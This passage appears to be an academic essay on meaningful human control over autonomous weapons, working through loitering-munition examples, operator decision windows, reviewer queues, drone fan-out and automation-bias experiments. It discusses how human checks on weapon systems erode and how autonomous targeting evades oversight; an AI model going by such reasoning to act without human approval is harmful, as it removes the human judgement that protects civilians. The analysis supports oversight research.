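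In one passage Wood also makes control too easy to achieve. He writes that someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun and merely uses it negligently. That person is responsible for anyone the bullet hits but had no control over who it would be, and distinction is about who gets hit. The blind shooter does not meet the better standard Wood sets elsewhere, that users must know a system well enough to reasonably foresee its results and to narrow them.

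### One weapon with two sets of limits

Suppose a loitering munition carries a radar receiver and a camera. A commander limits it to attacking radars in a square of open sea, five kilometres on each side, for 20 minutes. An enemy warship is in the square with its radar on.

Merchant ships and fishing boats use radar too, so the target category alone would not protect them. Most of their protection comes from the limits on area and time. Before the launch, a patrol aircraft looks for other ships in the square. A ship travelling at 20 knots covers about 12 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the aircraft's crew must also search a belt of that width around the square. The whole search covers some 700 square kilometres, which is feasible. The commander then knows roughly which ships the weapon could find and can judge distinction and proportionality for this particular warship, much as if he were aiming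 a missile at it. An operator watching the flight would probably learn nothing that changed the judgement, so the lack of a veto matters little. It could still matter if, for example, the warship's crew surrendered after 18 minutes.

Suppose the commander now limits the same munition to "military vehicles" in a square of the same size at the edge of a town, for 12 hours from six in the morning. A vehicle travelling at 50 kilometres an hour could reach the square in that time from 600 kilometres away, and no reconnaissance can cover everything within that distance. The streets are empty at six, but there is a market at noon, and children leave school at three. An army lorry that was a proportionate target on waste ground at dawn may be parked outside the school by the afternoon. The commander knew neither the vehicle nor the place of the attack at launch, and so cannot have weighed the harm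 to bystanders.

The category "military vehicle" makes things worse because it does not match the set of lawful targets. An army ambulance is a military vehicle, but the law protects it. A lorry that the army has sold to a builder may look military although it is now civilian, while a pickup carrying fighters may be a lawful target and look like any other pickup. Whether the weapon tells these apart depends on which pictures the programmers labelled as military, perhaps years earlier and in another country.

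At sea, what the commander knows at launch stays true until the attack, and the receiver detects something that distinguishes the lawful target. Neither is true near the town, so tracking fails there, although it succeeds at sea with the same machine. Tracing also fails near the town unless the commander at least understands that he cannot foresee whom the weapon will hit. If he understands this and launches it anyway, he is responsible for taking the risk but does not control who is hit.

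A defender of prior constraints could fix much of this by tightening them. The commander could replace "military vehicles" with tanks, require matching readings from several sensors, exclude the streets around the school and operate only at night. He could also divide the 12 hours into 20-minute periods and renew the permission for each only after a fresh look at the town, which would mean 36 decisions. This would restore a good deal of control, but it would again depend on a person staying attentive while growing tired, which the reply was meant to avoid.

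### Surprise, vague categories and learning

Defenders point out that any weapon can have unexpected results. Wood describes a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, aware that a civilian might be inside. The soldier controls the grenade and takes a justified risk, even if a civilian is killed. Wood also notes that circumstances can change while a bullet is in the air. He concedes that users need to take more precautions as distance and delay increase, but denies that distance or delay alone removes control. That seems right, but a grenade, like the thrown stone, lands almost at once. In a busy enough place, if the delay is long enough, the only adequate precaution is not to launch the weapon.

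In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* (2019), Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, who belong to the same committee as Schwarz, use the military distinction between deliberate and dynamic targeting. Deliberate targeting is directed at objectives that people know about in advance and can map, while dynamic targeting pursues whatever targets turn up. They accept that control at the planning stage can have some value for deliberate targeting. They reject it for dynamic targeting among civilians, because the state would owe civilians a duty of care that its agents could no longer act to fulfil. The ICRC raised a similar objection in 2019, saying that such "control in the wider loop" does not adequately capture what the law of war requires.

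The enemy can also cause surprises on purpose. Once he learns that the munition homes on radar, he can put a transmitter on a fishing boat. Keeping the munition active only briefly gives him less time to react, but the commander still has to anticipate the trick before launch.

Describing the target by physical features that a sensor can detect partly solves the problem of vague categories. The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, gives the example of a rule to shoot only at weapon-carrying bipeds in light blue uniforms that are not close to other bipeds. A person can write such a rule and predict a good deal from it. But Miller argues that physical features only stand in for moral and legal ones, and that nobody has found a dependable correlation between the two. His rule would also fit a soldier trying to surrender with a rifle still on his shoulder.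 Physical features work fairly well as a substitute when the targets are tanks, since few civilians drive them, but they work poorly for "military vehicles" and worse for people. The case for prior constraints is therefore much stronger when the targets are objects.

Defenders of this reply make some concessions about weapons that learn. Wood excludes weapons that continue to learn in the field, because his argument assumes that people have ultimate control over the program a weapon follows. Miller is less strict and thinks that people may keep enough control over a learning weapon if it cannot update itself during a mission, has little firepower and a short range, and operates where there are no civilians.

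Freezing the software in this way keeps its behaviour from changing, but people may still not understand it. A network that mistakes dogs on snow for wolves will go on doing so. *Reliability Standards* replies that combat dogs and human soldiers are also opaque but can be highly reliable. The comparison is fair, but according to the same article even a rifle has no single reliability figure. It jams more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, and less often if its owner keeps it clean. A commander therefore learns little from tests on a range about how a weapon will perform around this town.

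### Control spread across the targeting process

A commander rarely makes these judgements alone. Wood, citing the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof, writes that operating procedures, limits on deployment and target settings produce complex and sometimes distributed control over weapons. If so, anyone who looks only at the moment of firing will miss much of that control.

Miller describes a drone strike that works this way. A soldier reports a man digging in the ground who may be laying a bomb. The drone's crew films him from several angles, analysts conclude that it is a bomb, the commander gives the order and the operator fires. With an autonomous weapon, the people who programmed it, tested it and set its limits also contribute to the strike. The legal scholar Mark Roorda argues from NATO's targeting procedures that control before activation can be enough, even if nobody takes part in the attack.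 In his view, commanders who follow the procedures will use the weapon only where it behaves as they intend, and those who use it elsewhere are to blame.

But where many people contribute, each may rely on the others. The testers assume that planners will keep the weapon away from towns, the planners assume that the tests covered towns, and the commander trusts them both. Against Roorda, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven object that a procedure can oblige a commander to understand a weapon without ensuring that he does. They cite Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, who listed what a general would have to consider before deploying one:

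- its range, accuracy and explosive power compared with weapons that people operate, and whether civilians may be present
- its ability to comply with the law in that particular place
- whether the mission needs closer human supervision
- whether the staff could switch the weapon off at once
- whether the enemy could tamper with its software or take it over
- how well its operators are trained

A competent staff could probably answer all of these questions for a weapon active for 20 minutes at sea. But nobody can settle the legal question at six in the morning for a weapon that will be active near the town for 12 hours, because the answer depends on who will be there in the afternoon.

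Miller answers the worry about many contributors with a theory of joint responsibility. People who act together towards a shared end, each relying on the others, are individually responsible for their own contributions and jointly responsible for the outcome. Armed forces can make these responsibilities part of people's jobs and punish a commander more severely than a subordinate. The theory fits the drone crew well but is harder to apply to a programmer who trained image software years ago and has never heard of the town, although Miller would hold designers partly to blame if they knew how unpredictable the weapon was. The theory identifies who is accountable for an attack, but it does not show that any of them could have prevented it.

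Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have the better answer because theirs is stricter. They require one person to have both the technical and the moral understanding, so it is not enough for several people to have part of it each. They want training and licensing to produce such people, and designers to build systems that users can check. They compare this with a pilot whose collision-avoidance system takes over in a split-second emergency. The pilot must find out beforehand, or have others find out, whether the system will let him do what he ought to do. If he could not have known because the designers did their work badly, responsibility shifts to the designers. In an armed force, the commander who authorises the weapon's use is the natural person to meet the condition. An inspector could test this by asking the commander what the weapon would do if an ambulance drove into the area.

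### How much control each weapon needs

If limits set in advance can be enough at sea but not near a town, a single rule for all weapons will be too strict in one case or too lax in the other. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore propose that the amount of control required should depend on the weapon's task, its surroundings and the way it works. Under their proposal, control must always prevent malfunctions from turning into attacks on civilians, keep somebody accountable, and leave decisions about people's lives to a moral agent. They adapt five levels of control from Noel Sharkey.

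| Level | Who does what | Where Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept it |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere, as the default |
| L2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | Everywhere, as the default |
| L3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | Targets already chosen in planning; places without civilians, such as the high seas or deserts |
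| L4 | The weapon selects and attacks, and a person can override it | Defence of occupied sites and vehicles, as with Phalanx |
| L5 | The weapon selects and attacks within goals set before activation | Nowhere |

States would have to agree on each exception to L1 and L2 and write it as an "if-then" rule. For example, if a weapon only defends a crewed ship against incoming missiles, then L4 is enough. The ability to loiter, learn or swarm would count in favour of the higher levels of human control, because it makes a weapon harder to predict. Amoroso and Tamburrini admit that some defences may be too fast for people to follow. For these they suggest displays that might colour incoming objects by how closely they resemble known projectiles.

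The proposal excludes both versions of the worked example because both are L5. This is right for the town but seems too strict at sea, where the person approving the attack would probably know nothing that the commander had not known 20 minutes earlier. Requiring approval causes little difficulty while the radio link works, but if the enemy jams it, the weapon cannot attack at all. States could solve this with a further exception for very small areas and very short times, which would fit the proposal's method.

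Miller draws the line in nearly the same place. He would prohibit weapons that nobody can override after activation and accept, under strict conditions, some that a person can override. He prefers a weapon that needs human approval where one can do the job. He finds it very hard to see why anyone would design a weapon without an override, but jamming is an obvious reason. His own remarks on learning weapons also count against a complete prohibition, because he says there that control is a matter of degree and depends on factors such as firepower, range and the presence of civilians. All of these factors favor the munition at sea. In this paper he mostly assumes that weapons without an override are inconsistent with meaningful human control.

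Miller is more helpful on what makes an override worth having. In the easiest case, the weapon pauses after selecting a target, and people have enough time and information to judge each attack. When many aircraft attack at once, nobody can judge them one by one, but a commander can still decide when to start and stop the defence. The hardest case is a single attacker close to civilians. Somebody could press the button but could not reach an informed judgement in time, and if the attacker gets through, many more civilians will die. Miller calls this an acute dilemma and thinks using the weapon could still be justified. If it is, the justification has to come from the decision to deploy the weapon, because the override gives nobody a chance to judge. Which case a crew faces depends on how many seconds it has compared with how many it needs to reach a judgement.

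## Calculating how much time an operator has

A crew's decision window is the time from when the radar picks up a missile until it hits, minus the time the sensors and software need to track and classify it and the time the defence needs to respond, including the flight of any interceptor.

Decision window = time to impact − sensing and classification − response

The figures in this example do not describe a real system. A ship's radar detects a missile 25 kilometres away, and sensing and response together take 20 seconds.

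| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time to impact | 83 seconds | 28 seconds |
| Sensing, classification and response | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Decision window | 63 seconds | 8 seconds |

The second missile is three times as fast but leaves the crew only an eighth of the time, because the 20 seconds stay the same at any speed. At 1,250 metres a second, the crew would have no time left. Faster computers on the ship give the crew an extra second for every second they save on classification.

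Civil aviation gives a rough idea of how long people need to react. The FAA circular *Pilots’ Role in Collision Avoidance* (2022) lists the time a US pilot needs for each step in avoiding another aircraft, using figures that go back to the US Naval Aviation Safety Center. The pilot needs 0.1 seconds to see the object, 1 second to recognise it as an aircraft, 5 to realise that the two aircraft are on a collision course, 4 to decide whether to turn left or right, and 0.4 to move the controls. These steps take 10.5 seconds in total, and the aircraft takes another 2 to respond.

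A crew that needed 10.5 seconds would have ample time against the slow missile but would be almost 3 seconds late against the fast one. Even if the sensors did all the seeing and recognising, the crew would need 9.4 seconds and have only 8. The exact seconds are not reliable, though, because the margin is small, and a radar that detected the fast missile at 27.5 kilometres would give the crew just enough time.

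The pilot also has an easier decision, since he only has to choose a direction, while a crew may have to work out whether the object is a missile or an airliner. But a crew that expects an attack and has already decided what it will fire at may need less time than a surprised pilot.

### One reviewer and a stream of targets

People who review targets recommended by software may have longer for each one, but the next target can arrive before they have finished. Suppose a target arrives every 10 seconds and a proper check takes 30 seconds. Multiplying the arrival rate (0.1 per second) by the time per check gives 3, which means there is enough work for three people. In an hour, 360 targets arrive and one reviewer checks 120, leaving 240 waiting. The last of them will wait two more hours, and the queue will keep growing while targets arrive at this rate.

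Three reviewers could keep up only if every target arrived exactly on schedule and every check took exactly 30 seconds. In practice, some reviewers sit idle during lulls, and three people have no spare capacity to make up the lost time, so the queue still grows without limit. Four people would be busy 75 per cent of the time. That may still be too much, because Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. It would take five people to stay below that level.

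An armed force without five reviewers can get rid of the queue by shortening the check. One person can keep up by spending less than 10 seconds on each target, and the number of reviewed targets will be just as high, so it won't show that the checks were shorter.

### How many vehicles one person can supervise

In robotics research, "fan-out" is the number of vehicles one person can run at an acceptable standard. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits the fan-out formula to Olsen and Goodrich, who proposed it in 2003.

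Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long an operator can leave a vehicle alone before its performance drops too far, and interaction time is how long he needs to restore that performance. If he can leave each drone alone for 120 seconds and needs 30 seconds to deal with it, his fan-out, the number of drones he can control, is 120 ÷ 30 + 1 = 5. While he attends to one drone, the other four operate without him, and he returns to each one just as its 120 seconds run out.

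This assumes that the operator notices every problem immediately and that no two drones need him at the same moment. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time. A drone may wait in a queue because people can solve only one complex problem at a time, or because the operator has lost situation awareness and does not know it needs help.

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

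If each drone in the example waits 10 seconds in the queue and 20 seconds unnoticed, fan-out falls to 120 ÷ (30 + 30) + 1 = 3.

Cummings and Mitchell tested their version in a simulation with 12 people, nine of them officer cadets or serving officers. Each person supervised four drones on a mission to destroy air defences, in two half-hour sessions. Including the waiting times measured in the busier session cut the predicted number of drones per operator by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the software. Unnoticed problems caused 63 per cent of the waiting in the quieter session and 72 per cent in the busier one.

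The most automated version of the software armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds. Although this should have left little waiting, predicted capacity still fell by 36 per cent because operators failed to notice when a drone needed them. Another version showed busy periods in advance and suggested ways to spread the work, but its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against applying the numbers elsewhere. They also say their formula gives an upper limit on how many drones a person can manage, not a forecast.

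An operator can supervise many more vehicles when the vehicles work together. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) report that one person supervised a swarm of this size in field exercises for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The commander completed the missions, although the estimated workload often crossed the threshold for overload. In an Oregon State University news release, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback, who chooses a play and makes small adjustments. The commander directs many robots with one command instead of driving each one, which cuts the interaction time per robot and raises fan-out.

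This is good evidence that one person can direct a swarm, but not that one person can judge each attack it might make. If the commander spends 30 seconds on an order to 100 robots, each robot gets an average of 0.3 seconds of attention. The order may still be sound if it sets a constraint in advance, such as limiting the robots to a small area without civilians, but then the control comes from that constraint and not from supervision.

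There is also no fixed limit on the number of robots per operator that a government could write into a rule. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes a search task in which the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight, but adds that some other tasks have no such plateau. Sudden changes in the number may matter too. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), Hunt, Landowska and colleagues showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones, one of which vanished partway through, and asked for its colour. Accuracy was about the same whether the number of drones had risen by two or four since the previous clip, but it fell after a rise of eight. The participants were members of the public doing a harmless task online. If the effect carries over to air defence, an enemy could exploit it by sending drones in sudden waves.

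### What happens when the operator falls behind

Every system with a human check needs a default for when the operator has not answered. A weapon that requires approval holds fire, while one that gives the operator only a veto attacks. The two work much the same while the operator keeps up, but when the operator is overloaded, the first can miss valid targets and the second can attack targets that nobody has checked.

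The reviewer in this example can check 120 of 360 targets in an hour. The calculation assumes that 5 per cent of the targets are mistakes, that he catches every mistake among those he checks, and that nobody checks the remaining targets later.

| Result after one hour | Rule of approval | Rule of veto |
|---|---|---|
| Targets checked | 120 | 120 |
| Attacks that nobody reviewed | 0 | 240 |
| Mistaken targets attacked | 0 | 12 |
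| Valid targets missed | 228 | 0 |

The default therefore determines who is at risk when the operator is overloaded. Requiring approval puts the side that is shooting at risk, while relying on a veto endangers people near mistaken targets. A veto is reasonable for a ship under missile attack on the open sea, because failing to fire may kill the crew and firing unnecessarily may only waste ammunition. With a list of buildings in a town, a missed target can usually wait until the next day, but a mistaken strike can't be undone.

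A veto also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible, because an operator who didn't object may have judged the attack lawful or may have been busy with another target. Requiring approval at least leaves a record that somebody acted, though it doesn't prove that he considered the attack first.

### What the formulas leave out

All these calculations are too optimistic in three ways. They treat the time a person needs as fixed, but people can hurry, and they judge differently when they do. They assume every check is sound, however tired the reviewer is and however much he trusts the software. They also omit the time an operator needs, after switching from one drone to another, to remember what the second was doing. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure this time separately.

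Other omissions make the formulas too pessimistic. They leave out the fact that crews share work, and that a commander who has kept civilian traffic out of an area has already settled the hardest question, whether a contact is civilian, before anything appears on radar. The formulas also don't account for how much information the operator has, and extra time helps little without information.

### Imposed and chosen speed

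In missile defence, the incoming missile's flight limits how long an operator has to decide. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) uses Phalanx to show how reaction time threatens to turn people in or on the loop "into liabilities". Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, may be a harder case. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told senators in May 2026 that he hopes a space-based interceptor could hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before it releases decoys. Detection and the interceptor's flight would take up part of that time, so an operator would have less than 90 seconds to decide.

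Even when the threat imposes the speed, the time a crew has depends partly on earlier choices, such as whether the navy relies on the ship's radar alone. In the illustrative case, a patrol aircraft that spotted the fast missile at 50 kilometres would give the crew about 36 seconds instead of 8.

In most planned strikes the military sets the pace, since a bridge or a depot will usually still be there the next day. Yet *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes software meant to speed up this kind of work. Getting options faster does not have to leave officers less time to decide, but it will if commanders expect them to approve targets as fast as the software finds them. According to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026), witnesses warned Congress in September that human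 approval may not be enough to keep humans in control.

Moving targets fall between these cases. If a mobile rocket launcher will drive off in 10 minutes and a missile takes 4 minutes to reach it, the staff have at most 6 minutes to decide. How much weight that deadline should carry depends on what happens if they miss it. The staff can choose to let the launcher go if it is only returning to hiding, so the deadline is less binding than it would be if the launcher were about to fire on a city.

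### The argument from competition

Many officials and defence writers reply that the choice is not really free, because the enemy will take advantage of any delay. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* gives the fullest version of this argument. It argues that software can cut the time for observing and making sense of a situation to almost nothing, but that the whole cycle still runs at human speed as long as a person decides. An opponent who removes the person will therefore run orders of magnitude faster. The piece limits this argument to decisions in which the difference in speed between attack and defence determines who wins. It begins with cyber defence, where attackers can now exploit some software flaws within hours of their disclosure.

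Senior American officials also cite the threat from adversaries. Harper (2026) reports in *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’* that General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, expects American formations to be "hunted by autonomous systems". Michael told the senators that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating", partly because of what adversaries could do.

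The argument is strong where the enemy's speed shortens the time to decide, as when a swarm of drones attacks a convoy, but much weaker for planned strikes. A depot on enemy territory does not become more urgent to strike because the enemy approves its own targets in a second. The enemy may gain an advantage by destroying more targets in a day, but the other side can respond by hiring more reviewers or defending its own depots better.

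In a memo quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, writes that military AI will be a race and "therefore speed wins". He means how quickly the armed forces adopt the technology, not how quickly they use it. Fast adoption can still weaken control if it cuts into testing, because commanders then know less about how often the system is wrong. Hegseth wants to remove barriers in testing and evaluation, among others, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes the memo for measuring success by the rate of adoption rather than by reliability.

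Critics of the race argue that it would leave everyone less safe. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, expect autonomous weapons to spread, start an arms race and make crises more likely to escalate. If both sides remove the human operator, neither becomes faster than the other, and no operator can stop a mistake. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* compares the danger to that of stock-trading algorithms reacting to one another. Each side can test its own weapons, but not how they will react to the enemy's.

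These are predictions, and armed forces may learn to manage some of the risk. Horowitz (2026) counts speed as one of several possible threats to stability and thinks that experience with AI may reduce automation bias. But the journal article *Artificial Intelligence* points out that the effect on stability may depend as much on what a state believes the technology can do as on what it does. A government that wrongly believes its rival has automated the decision has the same reason to join a race as one whose rival has done so.

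Checking a result is much easier than finding it. Software may have to search ten thousand satellite pictures to find one depot, while a person can examine that one picture in a few minutes. A reviewer can therefore catch mistakes without giving up most of the time saved, provided he is still willing to disagree with the machine. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece overlooks this when it argues that a reviewer who repeats the software's work defeats much of the purpose of using it, and that there is little point in having one who doesn't.

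## Experiments on people who check machine recommendations

Researchers who test people's willingness to disagree with a machine look for two kinds of error that automation bias produces. People make an omission error when they miss something because the machine did not report it. For example, an officer using targeting software might overlook a clinic beside the target because the software has not marked it. People make a commission error when they follow a wrong recommendation despite available information that contradicts it. The officer might approve a strike on a vegetable seller's truck because the software has labelled it a supply vehicle.

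### Eighty students and a flight simulator

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the experiment that much of the later work builds on. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, gives the full design. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, which happened 100 times. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and displayed an instruction. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

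Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 3 per cent of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, its users followed it 65 per cent of the time, and only one of them never did. On average, they estimated that the aid was about 82 per cent reliable, when it was right 94 per cent of the time both in announcing events and in giving instructions, so blind faith does not explain their errors.

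Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), a trade magazine article, argued that the gap should set off "alarm bells" about modern cockpits. But Skitka's averages by type of event show that the aid also helped its users.

| Type of event | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
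| 6 events that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 (implied by the totals) |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid led its users to about eleven more correct responses in some situations and about six fewer in others, a net gain of about five. That is a worthwhile improvement if all mistakes are equally serious, as they were in the simulator. In targeting they are not, because each of the four wrong instructions that the average student followed could be an attack on the wrong people.

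Skitka also asked the students who had the aid how they saw their task. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation among 39 people, but it suggests that reviewers can stop feeling responsible for checking while it is still formally their duty.

### Long watches and rare errors

The vigilance decrement is the decline in how many rare signals a person detects as a watch goes on. Watching is tiring even when nothing happens, and a person who has found nothing wrong for an hour comes to expect nothing and needs stronger evidence before raising an alarm. The decrement cannot by itself explain Skitka's result, because both groups sat at the simulator for the same time. The students with the aid looked less carefully because the aid seemed to be doing the monitoring for them. A reviewer on a real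 shift would face both the vigilance decrement and this tendency to rely on the aid.

A more reliable machine can make the remaining errors harder to catch. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Someone who sees an aid fail now and then has a reason to keep checking. Kahn and colleagues add that current AI systems tend to fail by producing plausible but false outputs, which a bored reviewer is unlikely to notice.

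If software recommends 1,000 targets and 100 are wrong, a reviewer who catches half of them will approve 50 wrong targets, and one who catches a fifth will approve 80.

Now suppose engineers cut the mistakes in 1,000 recommendations from 100 to 20, and a reviewer who used to catch half of them now catches only a fifth because he sees them so rarely. He approves 16 wrong targets instead of 50, so the better software is still worth having. But he stops only 4 mistakes, where he used to stop 50. The armed force approves fewer wrong targets because its software improved, even though its human check is much weaker.

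*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) warns against turning active controllers into passive monitors, especially when society still holds them responsible for the outcome. The reviewer who catches only 4 of the 20 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations is such a monitor. If one of the 16 he misses kills a family, he could be held responsible because he pressed "accept".

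### Random advice in simulated drone strikes

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online on simulated decisions to fire missiles. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to choose from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants chose again before deciding whether to fire. The researchers had reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had told participants that it could be wrong.

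When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58 per cent of cases in the laboratory and 67 per cent online. They almost never changed their answer when it agreed. In the laboratory, 72 per cent of their first answers were right, but only 54 per cent of their final answers were right after a disagreement. Online, accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent, which is worse than chance. The robot's appearance made little difference. People reversed their identification in 68 per cent of cases when a talking humanoid disagreed and in 65 per cent when a plain machine displayed its answer in a text box.

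These alarming figures do not measure how well people check, because the symbol had gone by the time the robot gave its view and participants had only a faint memory to check it against. They got no feedback on who had been right in earlier trials, and on average they were only about 55 per cent confident in their first answers. They also rated the robot better at the task than themselves. Someone in that position may reasonably defer to a partner who seems competent. The participants' mistake was to assume without evidence that the robot was competent, and an armed force could lead operators into the same mistake by issuing software without telling them how often it fails.

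Reassuringly, participants were less likely to reverse themselves when they had first identified civilians than when they had first identified enemies. Even in a game, the robot's advice was less likely to persuade people to attack than to hold back.

### Knowledge of AI in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied who is most likely to defer to a machine's recommendation. They thought earlier research, including a 2004 paper by Cummings on time-critical decision support, had mostly dealt with aviation or used narrow samples. They surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Ten times, each respondent had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI algorithm then made a recommendation, which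 was right or wrong at random, and the respondent could change their answer.

Reliance on AI rose and then fell as people knew more about it. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index. They estimate that people who scored lowest switched their answers after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, people who scored a little higher 25 per cent, and people who scored highest 16 per cent. They attribute this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. On their account, complete novices distrust AI, beginners think they understand it, and only experienced users know when to question it.

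The shape of the curve is plausible, but there is little evidence for its upper end. Three quarters of the answers came from people who scored below about 0.31 on an index that runs from 0 to 1, and only 25 people answered both knowledge questions correctly. Horowitz and Kahn also count every switch, including switches from a wrong answer to a right one, so the curve shows reliance, not error. The task was also so hard that most respondents had little reliable judgement to give up when they switched. In practice rounds without a time limit, respondents correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of 5, when guessing would have produced 2.5.

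### Military cadets

Among recent experiments, the closest to tests of serving personnel are those with cadets. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets' results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, they estimate that cadets followed wrong AI advice in 8.3 per cent of cases and civilians in 18.2 per cent, with margins of error that do not overlap.

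This is the best evidence so far that military people may resist automation bias better than the public. The cadets also relied on the advice more sensibly, switching in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues suspect that training explains the difference but say they cannot prove it.

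Other explanations are possible. In practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft and the civilians 52 per cent, so the cadets had better reason to trust their own judgement. The statistical adjustment may not remove an advantage that large. The civilians also took the survey in 2022, when people had much less experience of AI tools. Neither group used an actual AI system; the "algorithm" was a randomised recommendation with a label attached. The experiment therefore cannot show how cadets would treat a system that produces fluent arguments for its recommendations.

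In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months in a simulated command centre with an adviser, which was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. The cadets then faced an invented war and chose among five options, ranging from saving all the civilians, which would kill 6 million soldiers, to saving all the soldiers, which would kill 4 million civilians. After giving a first answer, they read advice to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, and 30 of the 62 changed their answer. The adviser then recommended the opposite, and 28 of those 30 changed again, 16 of them returning to their first answer.

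Forty-nine per cent of the cadets advised by the robot changed their answers, as did 48 per cent of those advised by a human, so the effect was not specific to machines. Changing an answer was not necessarily an error, because the dilemma has no correct answer and good advice should sometimes change people's minds. The second change is harder to defend, because the adviser had reversed its advice without giving the cadets any new facts. But some cadets may have changed their answers simply because they were asked repeatedly. The experiment could not test this, because no group answered the question three times without advice.

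### Rejecting good advice

A reviewer can catch every wrong target by rejecting every recommendation. In the example of 1,000 recommendations, he would stop all 100 mistakes but lose all 900 valid targets. A catch rate therefore means little without the rate at which the reviewer rejects correct recommendations. A reviewer who catches half of the mistakes and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the valid targets loses 45 of them. That loss may be acceptable in a town but disastrous for a ship under attack.

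Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for the unjustified rejection of a machine's advice. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people distrusted a normally reliable system after seeing it fail. Confidence in one's own ability has a similar effect. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, respondents who had identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, against more than 25 per cent for those who had identified none correctly. Skilled reviewers are less likely to follow a wrong recommendation, but they may also ignore a correct one.

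Kahn and colleagues report that both cadets and civilians rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that aversion is far more common than automation bias. The number of trials makes this doubtful. If 236 cadets each completed five easy rounds and received AI advice in four ninths of them, there were about 524 easy trials with AI advice. The comparison uses 516, so it seems to include nearly all of them, not just those in which the advice contradicted the cadet. In many of the supposed rejections, cadets were probably keeping a correct answer that the algorithm had confirmed.

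The same problem would affect the figures for wrong advice, but in the other direction. A cadet who had already made the same mistake as the algorithm could not switch to its answer. If the totals include those trials, the rates at which the two groups gave up correct answers were higher than 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. The cadets' advantage probably remains, but the experiment does not show how often soldiers reject good advice.

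### Students, simulated stakes and artificial errors

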